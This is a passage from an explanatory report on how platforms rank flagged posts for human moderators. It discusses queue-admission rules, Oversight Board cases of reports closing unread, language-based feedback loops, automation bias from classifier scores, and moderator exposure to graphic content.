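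Fixed thresholds also ignore how busy moderators are. Lykouris and Weng's rule adds a post to the review queue if the loss from relying on software, over the whole time people will see the post, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting (multiplied by a weight the company can set). If both posts stay visible for 50 hours, the loss is 25 for the advertisement and 200 for the footage. With a weight of 1, the advertisement joins the queue only if fewer than 25 similar posts are waiting, and the footage only if fewer than 200 are. Moderators have time for borderline advertisements on a quiet night, but they may not during an election, in which case the software's decision stands. Moderators next review a post of the type with the most items waiting, adjusted for how hard that type is to review.

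Lykouris and Weng measure how far each policy falls short of an ideal benchmark that also has limited human capacity. If software alone or people alone make all the decisions, the average shortfall can grow in direct proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay visible 100 times as long, the worst-case shortfall is only about ten times as large.

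Lykouris and Weng also criticise learning by upper confidence bounds alone, as Meta's system does. This method ranks a post highly when reviewing that post could prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't count the benefit of the label for later decisions. For example, software might misjudge a new kind of minor scam. Each post does little harm, so none rises to the top of the queue, but a few labels could correct the automatic decision on the next 10,000 posts. They therefore add a small second queue for posts whose labels would be most informative. It has priority over the main queue but holds only one post at a time, to limit how much of moderators' time goes to learning.

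This argument is mathematical and supported by simulations, but nobody has reported a live test. It assumes that moderators always find the right answer, which the disagreements at Pinterest make doubtful. The argument against fixed thresholds doesn't depend on that assumption, though. A company could act on it with data it already has by raising the threshold for admission when the queue is long.

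### Posts whose audience is hard to predict

All of these rankings depend on a forecast of how many people will see a post, and these forecasts are often wrong. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) studies how to rank posts when the forecast is uncertain but will soon improve. It compares three rules that companies use. LinkedIn's rule ranks posts by the probability of a violation. The rule from Meta's bandit system multiplies that probability by recent views, and the rule from QUEST multiplies it by all the views still expected.

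A small example shows how the two rules based on views can fail. A moderator can review one post an hour, and each hour brings one text post and one video. A text post does 2 units of harm an hour for five hours. A video does 3 units in its first hour. After that, half of the videos do no further harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units an hour for four more hours. Nobody can tell which videos will go viral until the first hour is over.

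Under both rules, the moderator always reviews the new video, because it does more harm now (3 against 2) and more total harm on average (15 against 10). The moderator therefore spends half the day on videos that were about to fade, and every text post does its full 10 units of harm. It's better to let each video run for an hour, then review it if it goes viral and otherwise review a text post. Waiting allows 3 units of harm per video, but it gives the moderator time to review half of the text posts. The average harm per hour falls from 10 to 8.

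Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a practical formula:

priority = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at *γ*)

The forecast applies the cap *γ* to each possible outcome before averaging. Suppose one post will certainly get 6,000 more views, while another has a 5% chance of getting 200,000 and otherwise gets none. An ordinary forecast gives the second post 10,000 views and ranks it higher. With a cap of 20,000, its forecast is only 1,000, so the first post ranks higher. If the second post starts spreading, its recent views will rise quickly and a moderator can review it then. It will get some views during the wait, but far fewer than 200,000.

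Simulations of the formula used real view histories of YouTube videos and made-up probabilities of violation. Moderators could review between 1% and 20% of the posts in the queue. Compared with the existing rules, the formula reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6%, or prevented the same number of views with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. These two results are compatible because reviewing the last posts that moderators reach prevents far fewer views than reviewing the first ones. A company with thousands of moderators would care more about the saving in reviews.

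The simulations assume that posts that break the rules spread in the same way as other posts. Gocmen and colleagues didn't test that assumption, and it may be wrong for posts that people write to provoke outrage. Their formula also leaves out severity, so it treats a view of a spam post and a view of a death threat as equally bad. This fits their goal of reducing the number of views of violating posts, a measure close to the prevalence figures that platforms publish. A company could multiply by severity, as Meta does, but it would then have to choose the weights again.

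### What Ofcom expects

Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) recommends that services which are large, or at risk of several kinds of illegal harm, prepare and apply a policy on which content to review first. This measure, ICU C5, is in Britain's online safety codes of practice, which have been in force since 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Under the measure in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft consolidated version not yet in force, a service should consider at least the desirability of limiting the number of UK users who encounter an illegal item, the severity of the potential harm (including harm to children), and the likelihood that the content is illegal. These factors closely match Meta's virality, severity and likelihood. A report from a trusted flagger, an organisation with recognised expertise,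 counts towards likelihood.

Ofcom decided against setting detailed rules or targets for moderation because it had too little evidence to specify every part of a moderation system, found no consensus on the best approach, and feared that a badly chosen rule could increase harm. The measure therefore sets no weights for the three factors. A service could consider all of them and still choose a constant that leaves the self-harm threat in last place. The service also doesn't have to publish its policy, and the measure covers illegal content, not everything that a platform's own rules prohibit.

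Another measure in the Ofcom draft reverses the usual order. When software matches an upload with a known image of child sexual abuse, moderators should review some of the matches and give priority to those most likely to be mistakes. A match is already strong evidence, so moderators can do more good by finding errors, especially before the company reports an innocent person to the National Crime Agency.

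## What a ranked queue leaves unseen

Suppose moderators on the example platform can review 2,000 of the 13,950 posts the classifier flags each day. The other 11,950, or about 86%, get no review that day. Unless a post's audience suddenly grows, it probably won't be reviewed later either, because the next day brings another 13,950 flags, and the highest-ranked of those go ahead of it.

If 70% of the top 2,000 posts are violations, moderators find 1,400 of the day's 5,000 violations. Another 2,600 are flagged but rank too low to be reviewed. The classifier missed the remaining 1,000, so they never enter the queue and moderators will see them only if users report them. Even with a perfect ranking, 3,000 violations would go unreviewed because moderators review only 2,000 posts.

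Reviewing posts in order of arrival would be worse. Moderators could still review only 2,000 a day, about 573 of them violations, and would fall further behind every day. After 30 days they would have reviewed 60,000 posts, a little over four days' worth, and would be deciding about posts nearly 26 days old. If the platform dropped posts older than 48 hours to keep up, whether anyone read a death threat would depend on how busy the moderators were when it arrived. A ranking at least takes harm into account, but if it wrongly ranks a post low, moderators may never see the post and discover the mistake.

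### Reports that nobody reads

At Meta, an automated score can determine whether anyone reads a user report, even though user reports are supposed to catch what classifiers miss. One of the two cases in the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerns an AI-generated picture of a nude woman who resembled an Indian public figure. An Instagram user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it and later closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

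Meta told the Oversight Board that its system could automatically close a report if nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours and its technology had not detected a high likelihood of a violation. Reports of child sexual abuse material were exempt. This rule saves moderators from reading many mistaken reports. But if the same classifier scores posts before and after a report, a violation that it missed the first time will probably get a low score again, so the report will start near the bottom of the queue and close without review. User reports are therefore least reliable for the 1,000 violations a day that the classifier misses, even though those violations are the ones that most need a report to be found.

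The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* described a similar failure in June 2026. In September 2025, someone posted an eight-second video on Instagram that, according to a user who reported it, used AI to impersonate a friend. An automated system that looks for harmful content likely to spread flagged the video the next day. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed when it stayed up. None of this ranked the video high enough for human review.

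Human review might not have helped, though. When Meta's specialists finally watched the video, they left it up for adults because they had no indication that the woman was a real person. The Board disagreed and ordered Meta to remove it.

Posts that Meta has wrongly removed can get stuck in the same way. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for girls. A moderator removed the post for praising a terrorist organisation, although Meta's rules allow news reporting, and a second moderator rejected the newspaper's appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the post then entered the High Impact False Positive Override queue, which Meta uses to find and reverse its own mistakes, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta said this was partly "due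 to the capacity allocated to the market" and partly because other posts had higher priority scores.

Meta ranked that queue by how sensitive the topic and the account were, how many people the post might reach, and how likely the removal was to be a mistake. The post had only about 300 views. But it was news about the education of women and girls, from a newspaper that claims more than a million daily readers, and the Board thought it should have ranked high enough for another review. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking moderators worked on the queue in mid-2022, and they also worked on other queues. Meta had restored the post that February, so this number is only a rough guide to staffing at the time.

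The Board chooses which cases to hear, so its decisions show how reports and appeals go unread but not how often this happens. In 2024, it said it had too little information about automatic closing to recommend changes across all of Meta's policies.

### How neglected posts stay neglected

Suppose that a classifier flags 1,500 posts a day in each of two languages, A and B, and that violations are equally common in both. The scores are accurate in A but only half as high as they should be in B:

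| Posts a day in each language | Real chance of a violation | Score in language A | Score in language B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If moderators can review 1,000 posts a day, they will review only posts in A that score 0.6 or more. They will find 700 violations there and none of the 900 in B. With accurate scores, they would review the top 500 posts in each language and find 800 violations. The error harms speakers of B most, but it also makes moderation less effective overall.

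Engineers then train the next version of the classifier on the moderators' decisions. After a month they have 30,000 new labels in A and none in B. The new version learns the latest insults in A but does no better in B, so posts in B stay at the bottom of the queue and again produce no labels.

The scores in B can also get worse. If engineers count unreviewed posts as harmless, they will teach the new version that 900 violations a day in B are acceptable. Managers may notice that moderators confirm 700 violations a day in A and none in B, conclude that B has no problem, and move its moderators elsewhere. The bonus that Meta's bandit system gives to rarely checked flags would counteract this if the system kept separate records for each language.

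Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the same kind of loop mathematically. In their model, one police officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Each discovery therefore makes the officer more likely to return to that neighbourhood and discover more crime there.

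If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of visits to the red neighbourhood will eventually settle somewhere between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. The officer never learns that the crime rates are equal. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the officer will eventually spend almost all their time in the second. From an equal start, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of belonging to the second neighbourhood, and each ball added for a neighbourhood makes further visits to it more likely.

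Residents' reports reduce this effect because people can report crimes regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 10% neighbourhood about 46.4% of visits, close to the 47.6% that would match its share of crime. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, using data from Oakland, California, the feedback problem persisted even with many reports. User reports could have a similar effect on a platform, but only if moderators read them.

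Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the officer spends 90% of days in one neighbourhood, the police should randomly discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. In their simulations, this brought the neighbourhoods' shares of visits close to the correct ones. The correction works on the same principle as weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, as described earlier. It would not help with language B, because moderators review nothing in that language and so have no labels to weight.

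Moderators, like the officer in the policing model, produce records only where past data sends them. But two differences should make the problem easier to fix on a platform. In the model, the officer finds crimes at the same rate however often they visit, whereas moderators who work further down the list in A find fewer violations per review. If they reviewed even a few posts in B, the company could see that their time was better spent there. The second difference is that an unreviewed post usually still exists a week later, while an undiscovered crime may leave no record. Ensign and colleagues studied only policing, so their results don't show how strong the loop is on any real platform.

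### Languages and markets

When a platform covers a language poorly, content in that language may be reviewed badly or not reviewed at all. In January 2025, two users reported a Facebook page with about 90,000 followers that covers news in Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991. A moderator took down the page and four of its posts for hate speech, although none of them broke any rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025), six moderators, including the one who made the original decisions, handled the appeals over the posts, and the removals stood. The appeal over the page never ranked high enough for review, and Meta's system closed it.

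Meta attributed the failed appeals to moderators' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and to software that automatically completed reviews when moderators stepped away from them. The Board identified ten more mistaken removals from Somaliland and concluded that Meta's Somali-language review had a systemic quality problem. If the page's appeal had ranked higher, it would have been reviewed, but the decision might not have been better. Mistaken decisions like these could also become training labels for the next classifier.

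The Urdu and Somali cases are evidence of weak moderation in those languages, but neither includes a comparison with English. The complaints from Meta's staff about its newer language models, described earlier, also suggest that moderation is weaker outside English, but they don't measure the difference.

Ranking by audience size also puts small markets at a disadvantage. A news page that reaches a tenth of the users in a market of 1 million has 100,000 readers, while one that reaches a tenth of a market of 100 million has 10 million. In a shared queue, the second page gets 100 times the weight. That is reasonable if every view matters equally, but it can leave the main independent news source in a small country without a review.

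Meta queues appeals separately by market, so posts from smaller markets don't compete directly with posts from larger ones. The number of moderators in each market then determines how far down its queue they get. The Board recommended that Meta adjust follower thresholds to market size when deciding which journalists get extra protection.

That protection comes from cross-check, a system that gives some accounts extra review before Meta acts against them. In October 2021, its lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included human rights defenders and political dissidents, but also valuable advertisers, whom Meta listed partly to protect its revenue. The Somaliland page was not on a list. The Urdu newspaper's page had been listed, but Meta removed it in an update before the Taliban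 post.

A shortage of moderators can also lead to more wrongful removals. During the Israel-Hamas war, Meta lowered the threshold at which its software acted on posts about the conflict. Meta's Oversight Board said this made the company less likely to leave violations up where human reviewers were scarce, but more likely to remove harmless posts, according to a decision quoted in The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*.

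### Gaming the queue

In mass reporting, a group of people reports someone they dislike, hoping that a moderator will make a mistake. If moderators wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they review, and the group gets 20 of a journalist's harmless posts into review, the journalist has about a 64% chance of losing at least one. The Oversight Board said that malicious reporting by people linked to the state was a significant risk in Somaliland, though it did not say that this had happened to the page. False reports also use up moderators' time. If 500 reach the top of the queue, they take a quarter of the day's 2,000 reviews.

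Merging duplicate reports helps when they concern the same post, and a platform can give less weight to reports from people who are usually wrong. Meta also uses its cross-check lists to protect people it believes are likely targets of mass reporting, but this works only for people the company already knows to be at risk.

Others try to keep violations out of the queue. Someone who posts many versions of the same scam can see which ones stay up and make more like them. A fixed cut-off helps them, because a version that stayed up yesterday will probably stay up today. Random checks below the cut-off make this harder. If each post there has a 1% chance of review, there is a 95% chance that a moderator will see at least one of 300 copies. Matching software can then remove the rest.

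### What the remedies cost

Any review below the cut-off takes time from posts above it. Suppose that the last 200 of the 2,000 posts that moderators reach each day contain 100 violations. The company could use those 200 reviews in other ways:

| Use of 200 reviews | Violations found on average |
|---|---:|
| Last 200 posts above the cut-off | 100 |
| Random flagged posts below the cut-off | 44 |
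| Random posts from the whole platform | 1 |

Moderators doing a purely random audit forgo about 100 violations for each one they find, and on more than a third of days they find none. But they can find violations that neither the classifier nor any user noticed. The audit is slow, producing 6,000 labels and about 30 violations in a month. If the platform has 20 equally common languages, that is one or two violations per language, too few to discover that the classifier is failing in one of them. The weighted samples described earlier give more precise estimates for the same work. Checking flagged posts below the cut-off takes even less work, but it can't find anything that the classifier didn't flag.

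Reserving some reviews for each language is a more direct way to break the feedback loop. In the example with languages A and B, suppose moderators spend 100 of their 1,000 reviews on the highest-scoring posts in B. They find about 60 fewer violations in A and about 80 more in B. The company also learns within a day that posts scored 0.4 in B are violations about 80% of the time, so it can correct the scores. If the low scores had been right and only 40% of those posts were violations, moderators would have found about 20 fewer violations a day than without the reserve. The company can't know which is true without reviewing some posts in B, so a small permanent reserve seems worthwhile.

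The company also needs moderators who can read B. The Oversight Board asked Meta to increase capacity in all languages for the queue that failed the Urdu newspaper, and Meta says it is moving towards having speakers of the relevant language handle all cross-check decisions wherever possible. The Board's 2026 decision also quotes Meta as saying that its newer AI systems can "increase capacity in any language based on need". That could relieve the shortage, but the company would still need people to check the systems' accuracy in each language.

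Another remedy is an ageing rule like the waiting credit Facebook simulated. This works well when moderators can almost keep up, because it stops a few posts from waiting forever. It can't work alone when seven flags arrive for every review. If priority rises without limit, every post eventually reaches the top, and moderators review posts that are weeks old, much as they would in order of arrival.

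Ageing, which raises an item's priority the longer it waits, makes more sense for appeals than for posts awaiting review. A post that breaks the rules usually does less harm each day as people stop viewing it, while a journalist whose page is down loses readers every day until someone restores it. A company could therefore move appeals up the queue as they wait and assign enough moderators to meet a deadline.

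A separate route for user reports would protect them from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose one in ten reports about unflagged posts is correct. If moderators reviewed 200 such reports instead of 200 flagged posts, they would find 20 violations instead of 100. But the classifier missed all 20, so those labels would probably improve it more than labels for another 100 violations it already recognises.

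Such a route is most useful when the person reporting knows something software can't. In the 2026 case, the user who reported the video said it impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta add a separate category for AI-generated sexualised impersonation to its report and appeal forms worldwide, and send those reports to dedicated review channels. At the time, Meta offered a specialised form for intimate images only to residents of Texas and Florida. The Board had previously recommended a separate queue for fact-checkers after a case about a manipulated protest video, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

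In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026, updated in September), Meta commits only to assessing whether a separate report category is feasible. It makes the same limited commitment on the Board's proposal to let people authorise friends or relatives to report for them. Meta warns that, without reliable checks on who has permission, people could make false claims against images that others had shared with consent.

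The law now sets a deadline for some reports, whatever their rank. The US Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of notification, and India requires them to remove non-consensual sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint. A platform that lets a valid report expire unread after 48 hours would miss both deadlines.

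## How scores change moderators' judgement and work

A classifier can influence a decision even when a moderator makes it. Suppose a crude joke between friends scores 0.8 for violent threats. The moderator may see the score and treat it as evidence. If the company hides the score, the moderator can still infer that it is high from the joke's place near the top of the queue. The moderator may also have just read nine real threats, which could make the joke look more sinister or, by comparison, more obviously harmless.

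A company could separate these influences by giving moderators the same posts and varying one thing at a time: whether they see the score, the order of the posts, or the share of violations among them. Most of the available experiments test visible flags and suggestions. The experiments on the share of violations come from outside moderation, and there is very little evidence on the effect of order.

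### What a flag does on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers review each other's edits and revert (undo) the bad ones. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A classifier called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. Volunteers who had turned on a feature called RCFilters saw a coloured flag beside edits that scored above certain thresholds. Yellow meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging".

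Volunteers would revert high-scoring edits more often even without flags, because more of those edits are bad. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore compared edits just above each threshold with edits just below it. If the threshold is 0.60, edits scored 0.599 and 0.601 should be about equally damaging, but only the higher-scoring one has a flag. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore good evidence of the flag's effect. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. They used edits within 0.03 of a threshold and fitted this model:

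log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α*₁(*s* − *c*) + *τF* + *α*₂(*s* − *c*)*F* + *w*

Here *P* is the probability that someone reverts the edit within 48 hours, *s* is the edit's score and *c* is the threshold. *F* is 1 if the edit is flagged and 0 otherwise, and *w* allows for differences between language editions. The two *α* terms capture the gradual change in reverts as scores rise, and *τ* measures the jump at the threshold. For yellow flags, *τ* was 1.23, which multiplies the odds of a revert by *e*^1.23, or about 3.4. On English Wikipedia, yellow flags raised the chance of a revert from under 6% to about 17%. Orange flags raised it from about 25% to 47%.

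The method would fail if editors could aim for a score just under the threshold, which is unlikely, or if something else also changed at the threshold. On some editions, bots revert edits that reach the red threshold, so the results for red flags are less reliable.

Volunteers tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account. Yellow and orange flags made reverts of registered and unregistered editors more equal:

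| Flag | Editor | Reverted just below threshold | Reverted just above threshold |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Among edits that scored just below the orange threshold, volunteers reverted those by unregistered editors more than twice as often as those by registered editors, but the rates were close just above it. The flags seem to have drawn attention to bad edits by registered editors that volunteers would otherwise have let pass.

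The effect was the opposite for registered editors without a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile), which is another sign of inexperience. Yellow flags raised their revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, but raised the rate for registered editors with a user page only from 4.0% to 7.4%. ORES's bias against people without user pages might explain this, but ORES is even more biased against unregistered editors, so the explanation works only if volunteers' own suspicion of unregistered editors was stronger than the bias in the scores.

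The jump in reverts could occur without automation bias, because a flag may lead someone to check an edit that nobody would otherwise have checked. If volunteers were reverting good edits just because of the flag, other people should undo a larger share of those reverts, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a slightly smaller share. For edits by unregistered editors at the orange threshold, a third editor undid 2.81% of reverts of flagged edits and 3.08% of reverts of unflagged ones.

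That is reassuring, but the number of disputed reverts still rises because flags cause many more reverts. It goes from about 10 to about 14 per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near the orange threshold. The third editor may also have seen the flag and made the same mistake, in which case the revert would not count as disputed.

### Moderating with a model's suggestions

When everyone in an experiment must judge the same items, a suggestion can't work by drawing attention to something people would have skipped. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered study of this kind, in which 232 people recruited online judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. The study counted the majority view of a large pool of annotators as the right answer. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven under each of four conditions. They always saw a recommended label, chosen by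 one demographic group within the pool.

With only that recommendation, participants were right 49.8% of the time. When they also saw a model's direct prediction, accuracy was 48.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Short written cues about things the recommendation tended to miss raised accuracy to 60.9% (95% interval 56.7% to 65.1%). With cues from an older method, accuracy was 48.0%.

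People therefore gained nothing from the direct prediction, although *ComplLLM* calls the model strong and its prediction the most informative help offered. They probably did worse with it than the model would have done alone. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it suggests that a score by itself can be a poor way to give moderators useful information. However, the participants were not professional moderators, and their accuracy of nearly 50% on a yes-or-no question suggests that they found the task very hard.

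People in another experiment did follow many of the suggestions they saw. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled themes in community discussions, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some saw labels suggested by a large language model, either GPT-4 or Llama. They generally felt more confident but did not work faster. On the main set of discussions, people spent 54 seconds per item without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

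The suggestions changed the labels enough to make the models appear more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues evaluated them against the assisted labels. The same effect could distort a platform's measurements. Suppose moderators would confirm 50 of 100 borderline flags without seeing the classifier's scores, but 60 when they can see them. The classifier's measured precision on those posts rises from 50% to 60% although the classifier hasn't changed. If engineers then train it on those labels, it learns to repeat its own mistakes.

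*Power Echoes* (2026) tested suggestions in moderation itself, but with only 50 participants, who judged disputes between parties of unequal power. Some received suggestions that they believed came from AI but that drew on the work of real moderators. Participants' biases persisted even with the suggestions, although some suggestions led people to support the weaker party. The suggestions were high-quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often moderators would follow bad ones.

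None of these three experiments shows that a person and a model together outperform the better of the two alone. *ComplLLM* had no group that judged without any recommendation, and the tasks in the other two often have more than one defensible answer, as moderation decisions do. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared decisions on real comments submitted to an American publisher. Ordinary users agreed more with the AI system's choice to publish or hold a comment than with professional moderators' final decisions. The differences were largest for certain kinds of comment, especially hate speech. A moderator who defers to such a system may therefore apply a different standard, which is harder to notice than a clear error.

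### Working in score order

Moderators may assume that posts at the bottom of a ranked queue are harmless, or may be tired by the time they reach them late in a shift. There is little direct evidence for either effect. Meta's live test of its ranking in August 2021 measured the value of the violations moderators found, but not whether the order changed their decisions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Huggle, a Wikipedia tool that sorts edits by likelihood of vandalism, might be fairer than flags. Flags make volunteers scrutinise an edit just above a threshold much more than a nearly identical one just below it, whereas a ranking has no such jump.

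A ranking can only work if moderators follow it, and volunteers often have their own priorities. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer moderators on Reddit. Reddit's queue combines posts that users have reported with posts that automated rules have caught. Of the 106 moderators who used it, 56 worked through it in order at least part of the time. Some started with the newest items to deal with live arguments, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer.

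Other moderators sorted the work by source. Some put reports from people first because they thought these were more likely to reflect real trouble. Others began with posts that software had filtered out, so they could quickly restore any harmless ones. One moderator wanted to see human reports first and automated ones later, but the queue's sorting options didn't allow it. A few cleared the easy cases first and then chose by age and severity.

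The survey relies on self-reports from moderators who chose to answer it. Paid moderators probably have less freedom to choose posts, since a company's software can give them the next one. But the survey suggests that engineers shouldn't assume moderators review posts in the order shown on the screen. If moderators skip high-ranked posts because the posts are difficult, the company may wrongly conclude that they ran out of time.

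A shared ranked queue can also send everyone to the same posts. About three-quarters of the moderators had at some point unintentionally worked on the same report as a colleague. Some avoided this by starting in the middle of the queue or at the other end, but in a ranked queue that would mean not reviewing the highest-ranked posts first. A company can prevent duplicate work by assigning each post to one person.

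More than 84% said they at least sometimes left the queue to find more context, such as the surrounding conversation or the user's history. If an interface makes this hard, moderators have less evidence of their own for questioning a score.

### A queue full of violations

On the example platform, 0.5% of all posts break the rules, but 70% of the top 2,000 in the queue do. A moderator who moves from reviewing random posts to reviewing the top of the queue sees violations 140 times as often, which could change what they count as a violation.

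Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Judgements shifted in the same way when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. In further experiments with dots, the shift occurred even when participants knew that blue dots would become rarer, or could win $10 for being consistent.

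A ranked queue makes violations more common among the posts moderators see. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of such an increase only with coloured dots, on 22 students. When the share of dots from the blue half of the colour range rose from 6% to 50%, participants became less likely to call borderline dots blue. Similarly, a moderator who has read death threats all morning might let through an insult that would have seemed serious among holiday photos.

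But other experiments found that people can become more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they became less willing to diagnose disease if it was rare. Without that feedback, the effect disappeared and may have slightly reversed. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes the same conflict in earlier research, where people were usually more willing to report a target when targets were common.

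So a queue rich in violations might make moderators more lenient if they rarely find out whether they were right, and stricter if they often do. Moderators who hear about mistakes only through occasional appeals are probably closer to having no feedback. Their standards could also shift within a day. Violations become rarer as moderators work down a ranked queue, just as blue dots did in Levari and colleagues' first experiment, so moderators may be stricter in the afternoon than in the morning.

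Applying these findings to moderation is a prediction, because the experiments used dots, faces, research proposals and medical images. None tested moderators applying a platform's policy to posts. A detailed policy with examples might keep moderators' standards steadier, although simply asking people to be consistent did not.

### Who sees the worst material

Moderation can be traumatic work, and ranking by severity deliberately puts the worst posts first. Suppose that 400 of the 13,950 flagged posts on the example platform are graphic videos, and that 20 moderators review 100 posts each. The number of videos each person sees depends on how the company organises the work:

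| Arrangement | Graphic videos a day for each person who reviews them |
|---|---:|
| Order of arrival, shared by all 20 | 3 |
| Most severe first, shared by all 20 | 20 |
| Most severe first, sent to 4 specialists | 100 |
| Same 4 specialists, after software removes 300 known copies | 25 |
| Shared by all 20, after software removes 300 known copies | 5 |

Ranking videos by severity increases the total number of graphic videos that moderators watch, because without ranking they would miss most of them. Sending these videos to specialists concentrates the exposure on a few people. The specialists may decide more accurately and have better support, but they spend their whole day watching graphic videos.

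Supporters of automation reply that software can spare people much of this. Barnoy cites research by Ruckenstein and Turunen (2020), who found that commercial moderators often imagined leaving repetitive "cleaning" to machines and spending more time on "care", such as encouraging good discussion. The table partly supports that hope, because nobody has to watch a video 300 more times if software recognises copies of it after someone has judged it once.

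However, the remaining videos are likely to be new or ambiguous, and a moderator may have to watch them more closely. People also have to look at graphic examples to train a classifier and check its errors. A lower count therefore doesn't guarantee less distress. To measure the effect, a company would have to record each person's exposure before and after changing the ranking or automation, and compare it with surveys of their wellbeing. Neither the Wikipedia study nor the Reddit survey did anything like this, so the case that severity ranking harms moderators rests mostly on arithmetic.

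### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the score until the moderator has recorded a decision. The system can still use the score to rank the queue. Hiding the score makes moderators' labels more independent, but it also removes useful information. On Wikipedia, volunteers without a flag to guide them treated unregistered editors much more harshly than registered ones. A company that hides scores should also consider hiding account details that have no bearing on the policy. Wikipedia hid such details from the volunteers who labelled ORES's training data.

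Even when the score is hidden, moderators see posts in ranked order and soon learn that most of those at the top are violations. Shuffling the 2,000 posts they will review that day would remove this clue, but urgent threats would wait longer, so shuffling suits routine material better. It also leaves the share of violations at 70%. To reduce that to 50%, the company would have to add 800 harmless posts, which would increase the number of reviews by 40%.

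A second review catches more mistakes when the second moderator sees neither the first decision nor the score. If two moderators each wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly remove 1% of them. If instead half of each moderator's mistakes come from misleading scores that would convince anyone, both will wrongly remove about 5.3% of harmless posts, and the second review will catch only about half of the first moderator's mistakes instead of nine-tenths.

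Most Reddit moderators in the survey said they consulted colleagues, but a colleague who has already heard one opinion is not independent. When two moderators on one team happened to review the same item separately and disagreed, the team used the disagreement for teaching. A company could arrange separate reviews for a small random sample of items. Reviewing everything twice would halve the number of items moderators could reach.

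A company can measure automation bias directly with seeded test items, which are posts with a known answer that it adds to the queue. It gives some harmless posts a falsely high score, shows that score to half of the moderators, and compares how often each half removes the posts. Detecting a rise in wrong removals from 10% to 15% would take about 680 decisions in each half, or about 34 working days if 20 moderators each reviewed two test items a day. The company could also place the same borderline posts in a queue full of violations and in an ordinary one, to find out whether the mix changes moderators' standards. The test posts must be copies, so that no user's actual post is removed.

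Seeded items are less promising as training. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare, and its data do not show that feedback solves the problem. Telling moderators the answer to every test item might even shift their standard in the wrong direction. Seeded items also take up review time, and graphic ones expose moderators to more disturbing material, so a company should use milder examples where it can.

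The software that assigns posts should limit each moderator's exposure to graphic material, because moderators who have to take the next item can't skip it. A cap of ten graphic videos a day would let the 20 moderators in the example review 200 of the 400. The company would need more trained moderators for the rest, or would have to hide those videos until someone was available. *HateBuffer* (2025) instead modifies the text of hate speech to protect the moderators who read it. Softer wording could make a post seem less serious than it is, so moderators should be able to open the original before deciding.

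## When AI companies' classifiers send chats to human reviewers

The moderators described so far mostly judge posts that other people can see, but AI companies also have staff read private chats. The Anthropic classifiers described earlier can block an answer without anyone reading the conversation, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies on people to decide whether a user may be planning an attack and whether to tell the police.

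### From a flag to a referral

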